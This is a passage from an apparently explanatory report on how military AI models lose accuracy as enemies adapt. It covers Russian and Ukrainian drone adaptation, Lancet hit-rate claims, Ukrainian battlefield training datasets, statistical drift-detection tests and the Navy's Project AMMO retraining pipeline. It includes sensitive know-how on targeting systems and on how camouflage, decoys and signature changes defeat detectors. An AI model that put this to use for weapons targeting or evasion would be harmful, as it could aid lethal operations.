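Steier and colleagues found that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data is useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how accurate the model can become. Suppose a force labels 10,000 images a month, and images more than six months old no longer help. Its useful training set then never exceeds 60,000 images, however long the war lasts.

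As a further check, they suggest the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way of comparing two sets of measurements. For any value of a feature, such as the length of a network connection, the evaluator works out what share of the old data and what share of the new data lies at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = maximum of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 30% of connections in the training data lasted under a second and 55% of this month's did, D is at least 0.25. The test takes little work to run because it needs no labels, but it compares only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change confined to P(y|x).

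Civilian researchers have built similar tests. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) turned ten years of network traffic into a benchmark for testing a model on traffic recorded longer and longer after its training data. The benchmark is for models that learn to flag unusual traffic without labelled data. Military developers are often short of labelled data too.

### Adaptation in the Russia-Ukraine war

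The war in Ukraine provides a long public record of two armies adapting to each other's drones. Much of it comes from the two governments, manufacturers, and analysts who study footage and wreckage, so few of the figures are independently confirmed.

How quickly an enemy adapts depends on what it is changing. *Out-Adapting the Enemy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that units adjust their drone missions daily, while each side keeps learning to mask signatures such as heat and radio emissions and to fool sensors with decoys. Equipment takes longer to change, though Army Technology quotes an assessment that improved countermeasures can make even the best drones redundant within a few weeks. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026), a defence analyst who wants faster American procurement, writes that Russian engineers respond to operators' complaints about one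 munition within weeks, but that America's adversaries in general take six to 18 months to adapt. Both figures may be right, since a new antenna is a much smaller job than a new guidance system.

Many of the quickest changes involve radio links and do not affect target recognition. But when Russian jamming cut the link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, Ukraine changed the guidance itself. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes this method, called pixel-lock. Before the drone comes within range of the jamming, the pilot marks the target in the video and hands over control. In each later frame, the software scores every patch of the image on how likely it is to be the target's new position. The drone steers towards the position the software selects, and the process repeats until the drone hits or misses.

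More expensive weapons have had pixel-lock since the 1970s. It compares the target with a picture of it from moments earlier, so it should depend far less than a tank detector on what tanks looked like in old training data. New paint should not make it outdated. The pilot can still mistake a decoy for a real target, and smoke or a similar object nearby might break the lock.

By early 2025 Ukrainian forces were also using Bumblebee drones, which can fly the last part of an attack autonomously. According to Ruzic, the drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring.

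The best-documented Russian example is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target with a warhead). Its manufacturer, ZALA, says it works with Z-16 or Z-20 reconnaissance drones and lists modifications that include a thermal imager for use in the dark, a modernised guidance system, longer range and measures against jamming. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Unleashes Next-Gen Lancet Drone with Extended Range and Deadlier Payload* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined the 2025 version found a new antenna, probably for longer range, and an apparently more powerful warhead.

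Machine learning is a more recent addition. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reported in July that Russian developers had added it to the Lancet and the Z-16 but had not yet scaled up the Lancet's use on the battlefield. Russian airborne forces were also adding machine learning and optical navigation to another drone, the Chernika-2. According to Ruzic, the newer Z-16E can detect, identify and track targets automatically.

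The thermal imager changes the images the software receives, and the machine learning changes how the software processes them, so both affect recognition directly. The guidance upgrade may do so too, but ZALA's description is too general to tell. The antenna and the warhead do not, although a better video link gives a human operator a clearer view. Counting every Lancet upgrade as an advance in AI would greatly overstate how often the AI changed.

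Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) attributes the figure to LostArmour, a website that tracks losses in the war. LostArmour counted 2,806 launches and 2,182 hits, of which 738 destroyed the target and 1,444 damaged it. Another 417 strikes had no confirmed result. By the site's count, only 26% of launches destroyed the target. Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* repeats the hit rate and attributes it to Russian media.

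The true rate may be lower, because a count based on published footage can miss launches that failed before anyone filmed a target. The 77.7% also covers the whole war up to January 2025, so it doesn't show whether the Lancet did better or worse as each side adapted. It doesn't measure target recognition either, because reconnaissance drones often found the targets first. In January 2026, for example, a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region after other drones had sent the gun's coordinates. By November 2025, the total number of launches was much higher, according to DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025).

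In 2026 Russia began to replace some of its piston-engined attack drones with jet-powered ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, who said that Russia launched five times as many jet drones in July as in June, and more than 2,800 in August. Ukraine intercepts 90% to 95% of the piston-engined drones but only about 60% of the jets. At those rates, about 1,120 of 2,800 jet drones would escape interception, compared with 140 to 280 of 2,800 piston-engined drones. Russia first increased its use of jet drones in late April and was using them regularly in its daily attacks about four months later, in August.

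Speed alone might explain the difference. The public figures do not separate jet drones that software failed to recognise from those that an interceptor recognised but could not catch.

### Battlefield data for training new models

Ukraine has responded to this pace by continually supplying developers with recent examples. Early in 2026 it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where defence companies train and test models. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the first datasets included ordinary and thermal images of Shahed-type attack drones, for training interceptors. Such datasets must be updated as equipment changes, since a jet engine probably looks different from a piston engine in a thermal image. By June more than 100 companies were using the platform, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are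 already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, and the government wanted computer vision and AI on every front-line drone.

Another platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million battlefield frames with objects labelled, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. That is more than 4,000 times as many images as the Portuguese Navy's sonar collection. Most of the data come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and Ukraine keeps adding to them. Janes reports that developers had used the platform to train a Ukrainian automated targeting system by August 2026.

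*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that systems trained on these data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% may be a share of only the targets that Ukrainian forces eventually confirmed by other means, which would leave out the best-hidden ones.

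In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister also offered allies access to constantly updated datasets for training drone software, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. A partnership with Germany followed in April and one with Britain in August. Separately, the US company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, as Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

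Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that up to a dozen British companies will work with the dataset inside a secure system and will not be able to download it. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, but the delay makes the data less useful against the newest Russian tactics. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, predicted in Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026) that the system with more data, and a better understanding of it, will gain the advantage. If RAND's findings also hold for images, the age of the data will matter as well as the amount.

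A model trained on real combat data can still face distribution shift when its mission changes. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from the British partnership should go to a defence site in Britain, to protect bases from protesters and hostile intelligence gathering. Protesters at a British base differ from Russian infantry in clothes, equipment and movements, so a model trained mainly on front-line data would need fresh testing before anyone relied on it there.

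### Which features an enemy can change cheaply

How long a military model lasts depends on the features it uses and how hard they are for the enemy to change, so the Marines' test and the record from Ukraine don't mean that every model will be out of date within weeks. The estimates below are rough judgements, since nobody has published measurements for all of these features.

| Feature | How the enemy can change it | Likely cost |
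|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture | Paint, netting, branches | Low, often a few hours' work |
| Posture, route and timing | Crawling, new roads, travel at other hours | Low, with some loss of speed |
| Number of apparent targets | Decoys | Low for a visual copy, higher if it must also match heat and radar |
| Heat of a parked vehicle | Thermal covers, engine off | Moderate, because the vehicle is slower to move or fire |
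| Size and length of gun barrel | Concealment or a new design | High, because a redesign affects what the weapon can do |
| Speed and heat of an attack drone | A different engine | High, with months of production |

Root drew a similar contrast after the DARPA test, saying that a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. An air-defence soldier told The Kyiv Independent that the Lancet could see the silhouette of Ukrainian equipment from far away even when crews had hidden it in bushes. The soldier could not have known whether software or a Russian operator had spotted it, but the shape was hard to conceal in either case. www1.ru lists 1,277 howitzers and self-propelled guns among the Lancet's targets. Artillery needs a long barrel and has to stay within range of its own targets, so crews cannot change everything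 that gives it away.

Malware is among the easiest inputs for an opponent to change. Malware writers can alter a program and send out the new version at almost no cost, and *Transcending Transcend* describes how the profit motive drives them to evade detection. A decay rate from cybersecurity data therefore probably overstates how quickly a tank detector becomes outdated. Some military models have no opponent who can easily alter their input. If a model forecasts engine failures in a force's own lorries, the enemy can affect it only indirectly, for instance by making the lorries drive longer routes.

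A durable feature protects a model only if the model uses it. Shaya's radar networks identified vehicles partly from the surrounding ground, which an army can change by parking elsewhere. Two detectors with the same test score can therefore stay accurate for very different lengths of time. Before fielding a detector, developers can check which features it relies on by altering one feature at a time in the test images, such as the paint or the background, and measuring how much accuracy falls with each change.

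Using several sensors raises the price of deception, because an enemy who masks only one signature no longer blinds the whole system. In the worked example, camouflage cut the camera's recall to 45%. Suppose that the force adds a thermal sensor, that thermal covers cut its recall to 45% too, and that the two sensors miss targets independently. If an alarm from either sensor counts, the combined recall is:

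1 − (0.55 × 0.55) = 70%

If each sensor has the original 5% false-alarm rate for ordinary objects, the same rule almost doubles that rate, to 9.75%. If the force instead requires both sensors to agree, a plywood decoy without a heat source will rarely raise an alarm, but recall for camouflaged targets falls to about 20%.

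## Noticing that a fielded model has gone wrong

To measure a model's accuracy, a force has to compare the model's answers with what was really there, and in war it can check only a few. Nobody can walk up to a vehicle behind enemy lines to see what it was, and a drone that could film the result of a strike may lose its video link or have a more urgent task. LostArmour, for example, could not confirm the results of hundreds of Lancet strikes. The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative, because they tend to come from open ground and good weather, where a detector makes fewer mistakes.

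Missed targets usually leave no record. When camouflage halved the detector's recall in the earlier worked example, alarms fell from 135 to 90. An officer who saw only the alarms could reasonably conclude that some of the enemy had left.

Damage reports are a poor substitute for inspection. From the air, a burning decoy can look much like a burning launcher, and two units may report the same vehicle. The enemy may have changed tactics again by the time an analyst corrects the record.

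### How many confirmed cases are enough

Suppose that a detector has been right in 90% of confirmed cases and its users want to know whether this has fallen to 80%. The share of correct answers in a small sample varies by chance, so they have to accept some risk of error. With a one-sided 5% level, a model that is still 90% accurate sets off a false alarm in one test out of 20. With 80% power, the test misses a real fall to 80% one time in five. The standard approximation for the number of cases is:

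n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. In 69 cases, users would expect about seven mistakes at the old accuracy and 14 at the new one, and the test raises an alarm at about 11. If the force confirms ten cases a week, it needs seven weeks to collect the 69 cases.

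| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 69 | 7 weeks |
| 85% | 253 | about 25 weeks |

All 69 cases must come from after the change. If half are older, the average accuracy in the sample is 85%, and 69 cases are far too few to distinguish that from 90%.

Wrong reports make a drop in accuracy take longer to detect. If one report in ten is wrong, in either direction, a model with 90% accuracy will appear to have 82% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), and a model with 80% will appear to have 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so the number of cases needed to detect the drop rises from 69 to 157, which take almost 16 weeks to collect. If every confirmed case began as an alarm, the test measures only precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and does not count missed targets.

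Some Russian and Ukrainian countermeasures appear within weeks, so a force that relied only on confirmed cases could finish measuring one tactic after the enemy had moved on to the next. A force also needs earlier signs, even if they are less reliable.

### Comparing new images with the training data

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same conditions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which RAND suggested for network records, compares one feature at a time. This is awkward for images, because a neural network typically condenses each image into hundreds of numbers. Testing 500 of these numbers separately at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms if nothing had changed.

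DataEval, a set of testing tools with funding from the Pentagon's AI office, includes methods that compare all the numbers together. One of them is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new images

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the images' numbers move further apart. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.4 between old and new images, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To check whether this could be chance, the software pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and repeats the calculation for each split. It raises an alarm if the real result is larger than, for example, 95% of the random ones.

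Because the test needs no confirmed outcomes, it can detect snow, fog, a new camera or unfamiliar paint quickly. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) evaluates several such tests on civilian aerial photographs. The researchers trained three networks on one collection of images and measured their accuracy on two others. On the harder of the two, the weakest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% and the strongest network's from 98.8% to 91.5%. The tests compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the old ones, and generally detected the change more often in larger groups. The Cramér-von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate for the weakest network even with 16 images.

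A drone can collect 64 images in one flight, but they will probably all show the same weather and much the same ground. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren point out that images taken close together in time are not a random sample of the conditions in the training data, so a standard drift test can raise an alarm over an ordinary cloudy afternoon. Their method accounts for context that is allowed to vary, such as weather, so a force could compare images from a cloudy afternoon with earlier images taken in similar conditions.

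Even a real change in the images may not affect accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms over harmless shifts. Large samples make this worse, because tests then detect trivial differences. One DataEval detector calculates as if it had at most 75 images, even when it has received more, so that it ignores very small changes.

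Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A few images of camouflaged launchers among thousands of ordinary ones will barely affect the averages. A change in what a familiar object means, such as when ordinary delivery vans start carrying drone crews, may not affect them at all.

### Why confidence is an unreliable warning

A detector gives each object a score for every category it knows. It is confident when one category has nearly all the weight and uncertain when several have similar weight. A rise in average uncertainty suggests that the images are unfamiliar. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* demonstrates this with a detector for everyday objects and sets of 200 images. The software first measured the normal difference in uncertainty between two sets of familiar photographs. Another set of familiar photographs differed by only 0.20 times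 that amount, while drone images of the open sea differed by 3.43 times. The test was easy, since aerial views of the sea look very different from everyday photographs.

Monitoring the detector's confidence has an advantage over comparing images: a change in lighting that does not affect the detector's answers will not raise an alarm. But DataEval's *Distribution Shift* warns that this method misses cases in which a model "remains certain, but wrong". The Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program of 2021 is an example, and a good decoy can cause the same kind of error.

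The signal is weaker still for single images. Almansour and Tonguz found that the standard confidence score was lower for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images would also have flagged 83% of the familiar ones, so an analyst reviewing every flagged image would save very little work.

### Comparing sensors or models

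A force can also run two detectors on the same scene and count how often they disagree. Suppose that a camera model and a radar model are each right 90% of the time about whether an object is a target, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

If new paint cuts the camera model's accuracy to 80%, disagreement rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. The force can detect the rise quickly because it can count disagreements on thousands of objects without confirming any of them. The count does not show which model got worse, but analysts can start by checking the objects on which the two disagree.

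The method fails when both detectors make the same mistake. Two camera models built from one pretrained model may share its blind spots, and a decoy with a heater and a radar reflector may fool both a thermal camera and a radar. Neither sensor can distinguish a van carrying drone operators from one carrying parcels.

### Random checks and operators' reports

To estimate how many targets a model misses, people have to look at images in which it raised no alarm. In the camouflage example, the detector at first left 865 of 1,000 objects unmarked, including 10 targets. After the change it left 910 unmarked, including 55 targets. An analyst who checked 100 unmarked objects at random would find about one missed target before the change and six after it, assuming the camouflage did not also fool the analyst.

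When targets are rare, analysts must check many random images to find one. In the Polish sonar mission with 21 labelled targets, 1,000 randomly chosen patches would contain fewer than one target on average. Analysts can improve their chances by checking more images that scored just below the alarm threshold, but they will then find fewer of the targets that the model scored far below it.

To get more from a small number of checks, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with the model's predictions on a much larger set of unchecked cases. Suppose a model's confidence scores imply 88% accuracy across 5,000 images. People check 50 images chosen at random and find that the model was right on 80% of them, while its scores implied 91%. The scores were 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 77%.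 This estimate can be steadier than one from the 50 alone if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. A method that uses no checks has to assume that the confidence scores are accurate.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, Garcia-Rubio and Heck used confidence scores and human corrections to calculate a "Drift Avoidance Value" for objects such as tanks and people, which warns users of drift. They tested a detector on 200 images and retrained it on the users' corrections, which improved its accuracy by 3%. The result suggests that the corrections are useful for retraining, but it does not measure how early the warning would come.

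Operators can report events that never appear in the images. Soldiers attacked by a drone crew in a delivery van know that "harmless" was the wrong label for the van, and an intelligence officer can learn the same from a captured order. Of the five methods, this one is most likely to catch a change in meaning. Its coverage is uneven, though, because crews report a launcher the model missed if it fires at them but may never hear of one that drives away. People who trust the software may also blame themselves for an odd result. A useful report includes the image, the time and the model version, so that developers can reproduce the mistake. Someone also has to work out what the reports mean, which US officials failed to do with the Israeli recordings of Patriot's timing fault.

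### Choosing warning signs before a model is fielded

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Pentagon-sponsored research centre, has studied how developers should choose among these signals. *Research Review 2021* describes an SEI project on object detection in satellite images, led by Grace Lewis. Companies at the time usually retrained models on a fixed schedule without measuring whether the models had become less accurate. Soldiers may act on bad answers if the schedule is too slow, but updating too often uses scarce bandwidth at the front and creates more chances for a faulty installation. Lewis's team wanted to predict when accuracy would fall below a set level.

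The team built one program to train a model, another to alter the images to simulate gradual, sudden or recurring changes, and a third to record which measurements responded. *Augur* (2022) turned this into a development procedure in which engineers simulate drift before fielding a model, then choose which measurements to monitor and what thresholds to use. SEI later released Portend, an open-source toolset for this purpose.

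Simulation helps with changes that engineers can foresee, such as snow or a failing sensor, but few engineers would have simulated the Marines who hid under a cardboard box. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* warns that adversaries may create inputs that fool both a model and its drift detector, and that thresholds for "unusual" data are somewhat arbitrary. It recommends treating such detectors as a last line of defence, behind thorough testing and monitors for known faults. The company Fiddler Labs supplied the US Navy's mine-hunting project with a tool that detects drift in images, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces.

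### What the US toolkit asks programmes to monitor

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit gives programme managers a checklist for each stage of a system's life. For fielded systems, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks them to check continuously that:

- the system still meets its performance goals and its task description is still valid
- incoming data are valid and secure, and new data do not make the system worse
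- no drift, change of operating context or new use has undermined it
- the people who use it are not making errors, misusing it or losing their own skills

Programmes must also have procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. The checklist gives no numerical thresholds. Under it, retraining should happen "sufficiently and frequently enough to remain relevant", so each programme has to decide how much lost accuracy is too much and how often to check.

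Each programme needs its own threshold for acting on a fall in performance, because a ten-point fall matters more in a weapon than in a forecast of engine repairs. A programme that does not set one in advance will have to argue about it after the alarm. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that instructions on what should trigger retraining and how to manage drift were weak or missing, and that supplementary guidance filled only some of the gaps.

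Hospitals offer a model for setting an alarm level. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a drift score with an alarm level of 10, which the researchers set in advance using data from a stable period. While the score stayed below 10, the software's measured performance stayed within three standard deviations of its average for that period. An armed force could calculate a drift score just as easily, but it would have far fewer confirmed outcomes to check the alarm level against.

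### What to do with a suspect model

After an alarm, the force needs to know whether the world has changed or its own equipment is at fault. A software change that darkens every image can look like a change in the enemy. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate the two by reproducing each suspected change in older data with known answers and measuring how far accuracy falls. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of the model's current accuracy and of how much a repair would help. The method cannot reproduce a tactic that nobody has recognised yet.

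Until the cause is clear, a commander can keep using the model, restrict it, return to manual work or withdraw it. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how good the alternative is. Suppose analysts without software have time to watch a fifth of all drone footage and find 90% of the targets in it, or 18% of all targets. A detector that has declined to finding 45% of all targets is still worth keeping if analysts can check its alarms and know that it misses more than half of the targets. If a weapon attacks without a person checking each target, a false alarm can kill someone before anyone has reviewed the evidence, so it is safer to stop using the weapon before investigating.

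Restricting a model lets a force keep using it where it still works. The force might allow a detector in open country but not in towns, accept an alarm only when radar data support it, or use the software to rank images while a person makes every decision. Each permitted use needs its own evidence. To check for a fall from 90% to 80% in each of four kinds of terrain, the force would need 69 confirmed cases from each, or 276 in total.

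A restriction also has to be specific enough for a tired crew to follow. The Patriot office's warning about long running times was too vague, whereas an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the error well below the limit.

Returning to an earlier version of the model helps if a recent update caused the fault, but the earlier version is unlikely to handle a new enemy tactic any better. Manual work is an option only if people can still do it, and a unit that has relied on a detector for two years may have fewer trained analysts and less practice at searching raw footage. To keep those skills, the unit would need to practice regularly without the software while the model still works well.

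## Retraining a model and getting it back to the field

Restricting or withdrawing an outdated model only limits the harm. To recover the lost accuracy, developers usually have to retrain the model on examples of the enemy's new tactic and install the corrected version on every vehicle that uses it. The update lag is the time from the enemy's change of tactics to the use of the corrected model in the field. Training is often a small part of this lag, and much of the rest is spent moving data, interpreting it, and getting permission to install the corrected model.

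The earlier invented example of the wedge-shaped mine can illustrate one update from start to finish. A navy's detector finds 90% of Mantas and cylinders but only 20% of wedges, and divers have just discovered that the enemy is laying wedges in large numbers.

### From a sonar recording to a training set

The navy first needs recordings of wedges, which it may already have lost. Stuart Wagner, then the US Navy Department's chief data and AI officer, said in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) that combat aircraft have so little storage that crews often record over one flight's data during the next. Similarly, if a mine-hunting drone kept only its list of alarms, the images of the wedges it missed would be gone and the navy would have to survey the area again.

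Getting the data off the vehicle is slow when the force is far from home. Wagner said that flying a hard drive from a warship to the United States is often faster than transmitting its contents. On a link that carries 10 million bits per second, one terabyte takes more than nine days:

Transfer time = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

The crew could instead send 2,000 image snippets of 50 kilobytes each, which would take 80 seconds. But if the snippets came only from the detector's alarms, they would leave out four in five wedges. The crew should therefore add images from the places where divers found mines, plus some chosen at random.

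Classification rules can hold up the data after they arrive. According to Wagner, the rules are so numerous and contradictory that officials tend to classify everything to be safe. Developers without the right clearance have to wait. MeriTalk reports that the Navy plans to automate some classification decisions by early 2027.

Labelling comes next. At 20 seconds each, marking the 18,253 objects in the Polish sonar dataset would take about 101 hours, or more than six working days for two people. A new type of mine takes longer, because a diver or a camera has to confirm what it is before anyone can label it reliably in the sonar data.

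Developers also have to decide which old training images to keep. A model retrained only on wedges may get worse at finding Mantas, so they mix old images with new ones. With 10,000 old images and 500 new ones, wedges make up less than 5% of the examples. Drawing each new image ten times as often raises the share to a third, but the model may then memorise those few mines instead of learning the general shape. Assembling the training set can take hours if the navy holds the old images and knows which ones trained the fielded model, or weeks if a former contractor has them.

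### From training to an installed model

Training itself is quick. Even on a desktop computer, the Polish team needed less than a day and a half for each detector. But developers rarely get the best result on the first run, so they may need several days to compare versions.

They then compress the model for the drone's smaller computer, often by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. A model with 21.5 million parameters, the size of the larger ones in the *Mine-JEPA* study, shrinks from 86 megabytes to 21.5. Rounding the parameters can change some of the model's answers, so testers have to check the compressed version as well as the original. A fleet with three kinds of onboard computer may need three versions. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a US request for better detection software for use at sea, mentions difficulty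 getting training data, running models on limited hardware and sending them over the air.

Testing on stored images takes hours, but a trial at sea has to wait for a vehicle, a crew and suitable weather. Approving a new version can take up most of the schedule. Wagner said software can wait months for the cybersecurity clearance it needs to run on Pentagon networks. He proposed letting analysts try new tools on isolated networks in the meantime.

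After approval, an official uses software that computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The drone uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file on the way. The calculation takes seconds, but delays occur when the key holder is unavailable or a drone has an outdated key.

The model is much easier to send than the sonar data. Even on a slow link of 100,000 bits per second, sending its 21.5 megabytes takes about 29 minutes. But radio barely penetrates seawater, so a drone has to surface to receive the model.

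To install an update, the drone loads the new model, tests it on a few images with known answers and reports the model's version number to the crew. It should keep the old model in a separate part of its memory, so that the crew can reverse a bad update with a restart instead of another transmission. Crews also need a record of which version each drone used on each survey, so that they know which areas to search again if a model proves faulty.

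### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the best-known public attempt to speed up retraining and redeploying models. The Navy was already using machine learning to find mines with underwater drones. According to Verdict (2024), it was concerned that its models were inaccurate and adapted too slowly to enemy attacks and new surroundings. One cause, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), was that the Navy updated the drones' recognition software only during hardware maintenance.

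In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) signed prototype agreements with Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. It chose them from 30 proposals, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. The five companies supplied the tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory continued to build the detectors.

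Domino's platform connected the other tools and gave three teams of contractors a shared place to work. Latent AI supplied the compression software, which reduces a model's use of memory, energy and computing power (Latent AI, 2024). Fiddler's software monitored the models and helped developers investigate mistakes. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* includes an example in which a model mistook a plane for a ship. Its raw scores were 2.07 for ship, 0.93 for plane and −1.45 for seafloor, which convert to probabilities of about 74%, 24% and 2%. The software showed developers what had misled the model by colouring the parts of the image that contributed to its answer.

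The Navy tried the whole process in autumn 2023 at an exercise called Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy office responsible for underwater explosive disposal, said participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent them back to operators. DIU reported that the time needed to update the models on the drones fell by 97%, from six months to a few days according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Crews could now send a model to a drone when it surfaced, without taking it out of the water.

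Other figures for the same project differ. On the day of DIU's announcement in June 2024, Domino Data Lab (2024) gave two weeks for deployment and another two for retraining. The company's later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days for each.

| Source | What was timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, as reported by Defense Daily | Updating models on drones | 6 months | A few days |
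| DIU's project leader, quoted by Bloomberg | Deploying a model | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study | Deploying a model | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days |

Cutting six months by 97% leaves five or six days, so DIU's figure fits Domino's later number for deployment but not its earlier one. DIU's figure is the better guide because DIU ran the project and was not selling the software. However, it comes from an exercise, and the public accounts do not specify when timing began or whether the few days included labelling and approval. If retraining and deployment each take six days and one follows the other, the total is 12 days.

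These announcements and case studies show that updates became faster, but they give no recall or precision figures for the retrained models, so it is unclear how many more mines the updated models found. Alex Campbell, who led DIU's work with the Navy, told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search the sea floor, with ten fewer sailors and missions two days shorter. This is evidence of saved labour, but a detector could also save time by raising fewer alarms and missing more mines.

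In April 2025 Domino won a $16.5 million award from a Pentagon programme for buying new technology quickly, with the other four companies as partners. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that the project was expanding beyond mines.

The Navy awarded another contract in April 2026. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) shows that the Navy committed to $16.6 million for the first year. Press reports gave the value as up to $99.7 million, which the contract would reach only if the Navy takes up four one-year options extending the work to April 2031. The official notice describes the purchase as machine-learning software and doesn't mention AMMO or mines.

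The link to the Strait of Hormuz comes from *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said the Navy could be ready for the move from the Baltic to the strait "in a week rather than a year". He was describing what the software could do, not a measured result from the strait, and the Navy did not immediately comment.

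### Reprogramming electronic-warfare systems

Air forces have handled a similar problem for decades in electronic warfare, the struggle to use radio and radar signals and deny them to the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) contains formal instructions for it. A modern combat aircraft carries a mission data file, which includes a library of known signals. In the Mitchell Institute's *AA Ep. 199 Transcript* (2024), host Heather Penney explains that the aircraft matches a signal to an entry in the library and then selects a way to counter it. If the enemy switches a radar to a mode that is not in the library, the aircraft may fail to identify it.

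Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* lists four steps for updating the file: detecting the signal, analysing its effect, reprogramming the file and fielding the change. Aircraft in contact with the enemy often detect the signal, and their unit sends the recording to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Specialists there work out the response and write the new file, in a different format for each type of aircraft. In 2023 the wing looked after more than 70 systems. One of its groups serves four military services and 44 partners, according to the wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group*.

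Updating a system took weeks to months in the Cold War, when a signal had to go back to a laboratory and the correction had to return to the field, Breaking Defense (2025) reports. A mission data file for the F-35 fighter still normally takes three months. When the Navy sent the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln to the Middle East earlier than planned, a joint Navy and Air Force team finished the file for its Marine F-35 squadron in six weeks, but the file arrived two weeks after the squadron. The team had to incorporate more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, then test, encrypt and package the file, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025).

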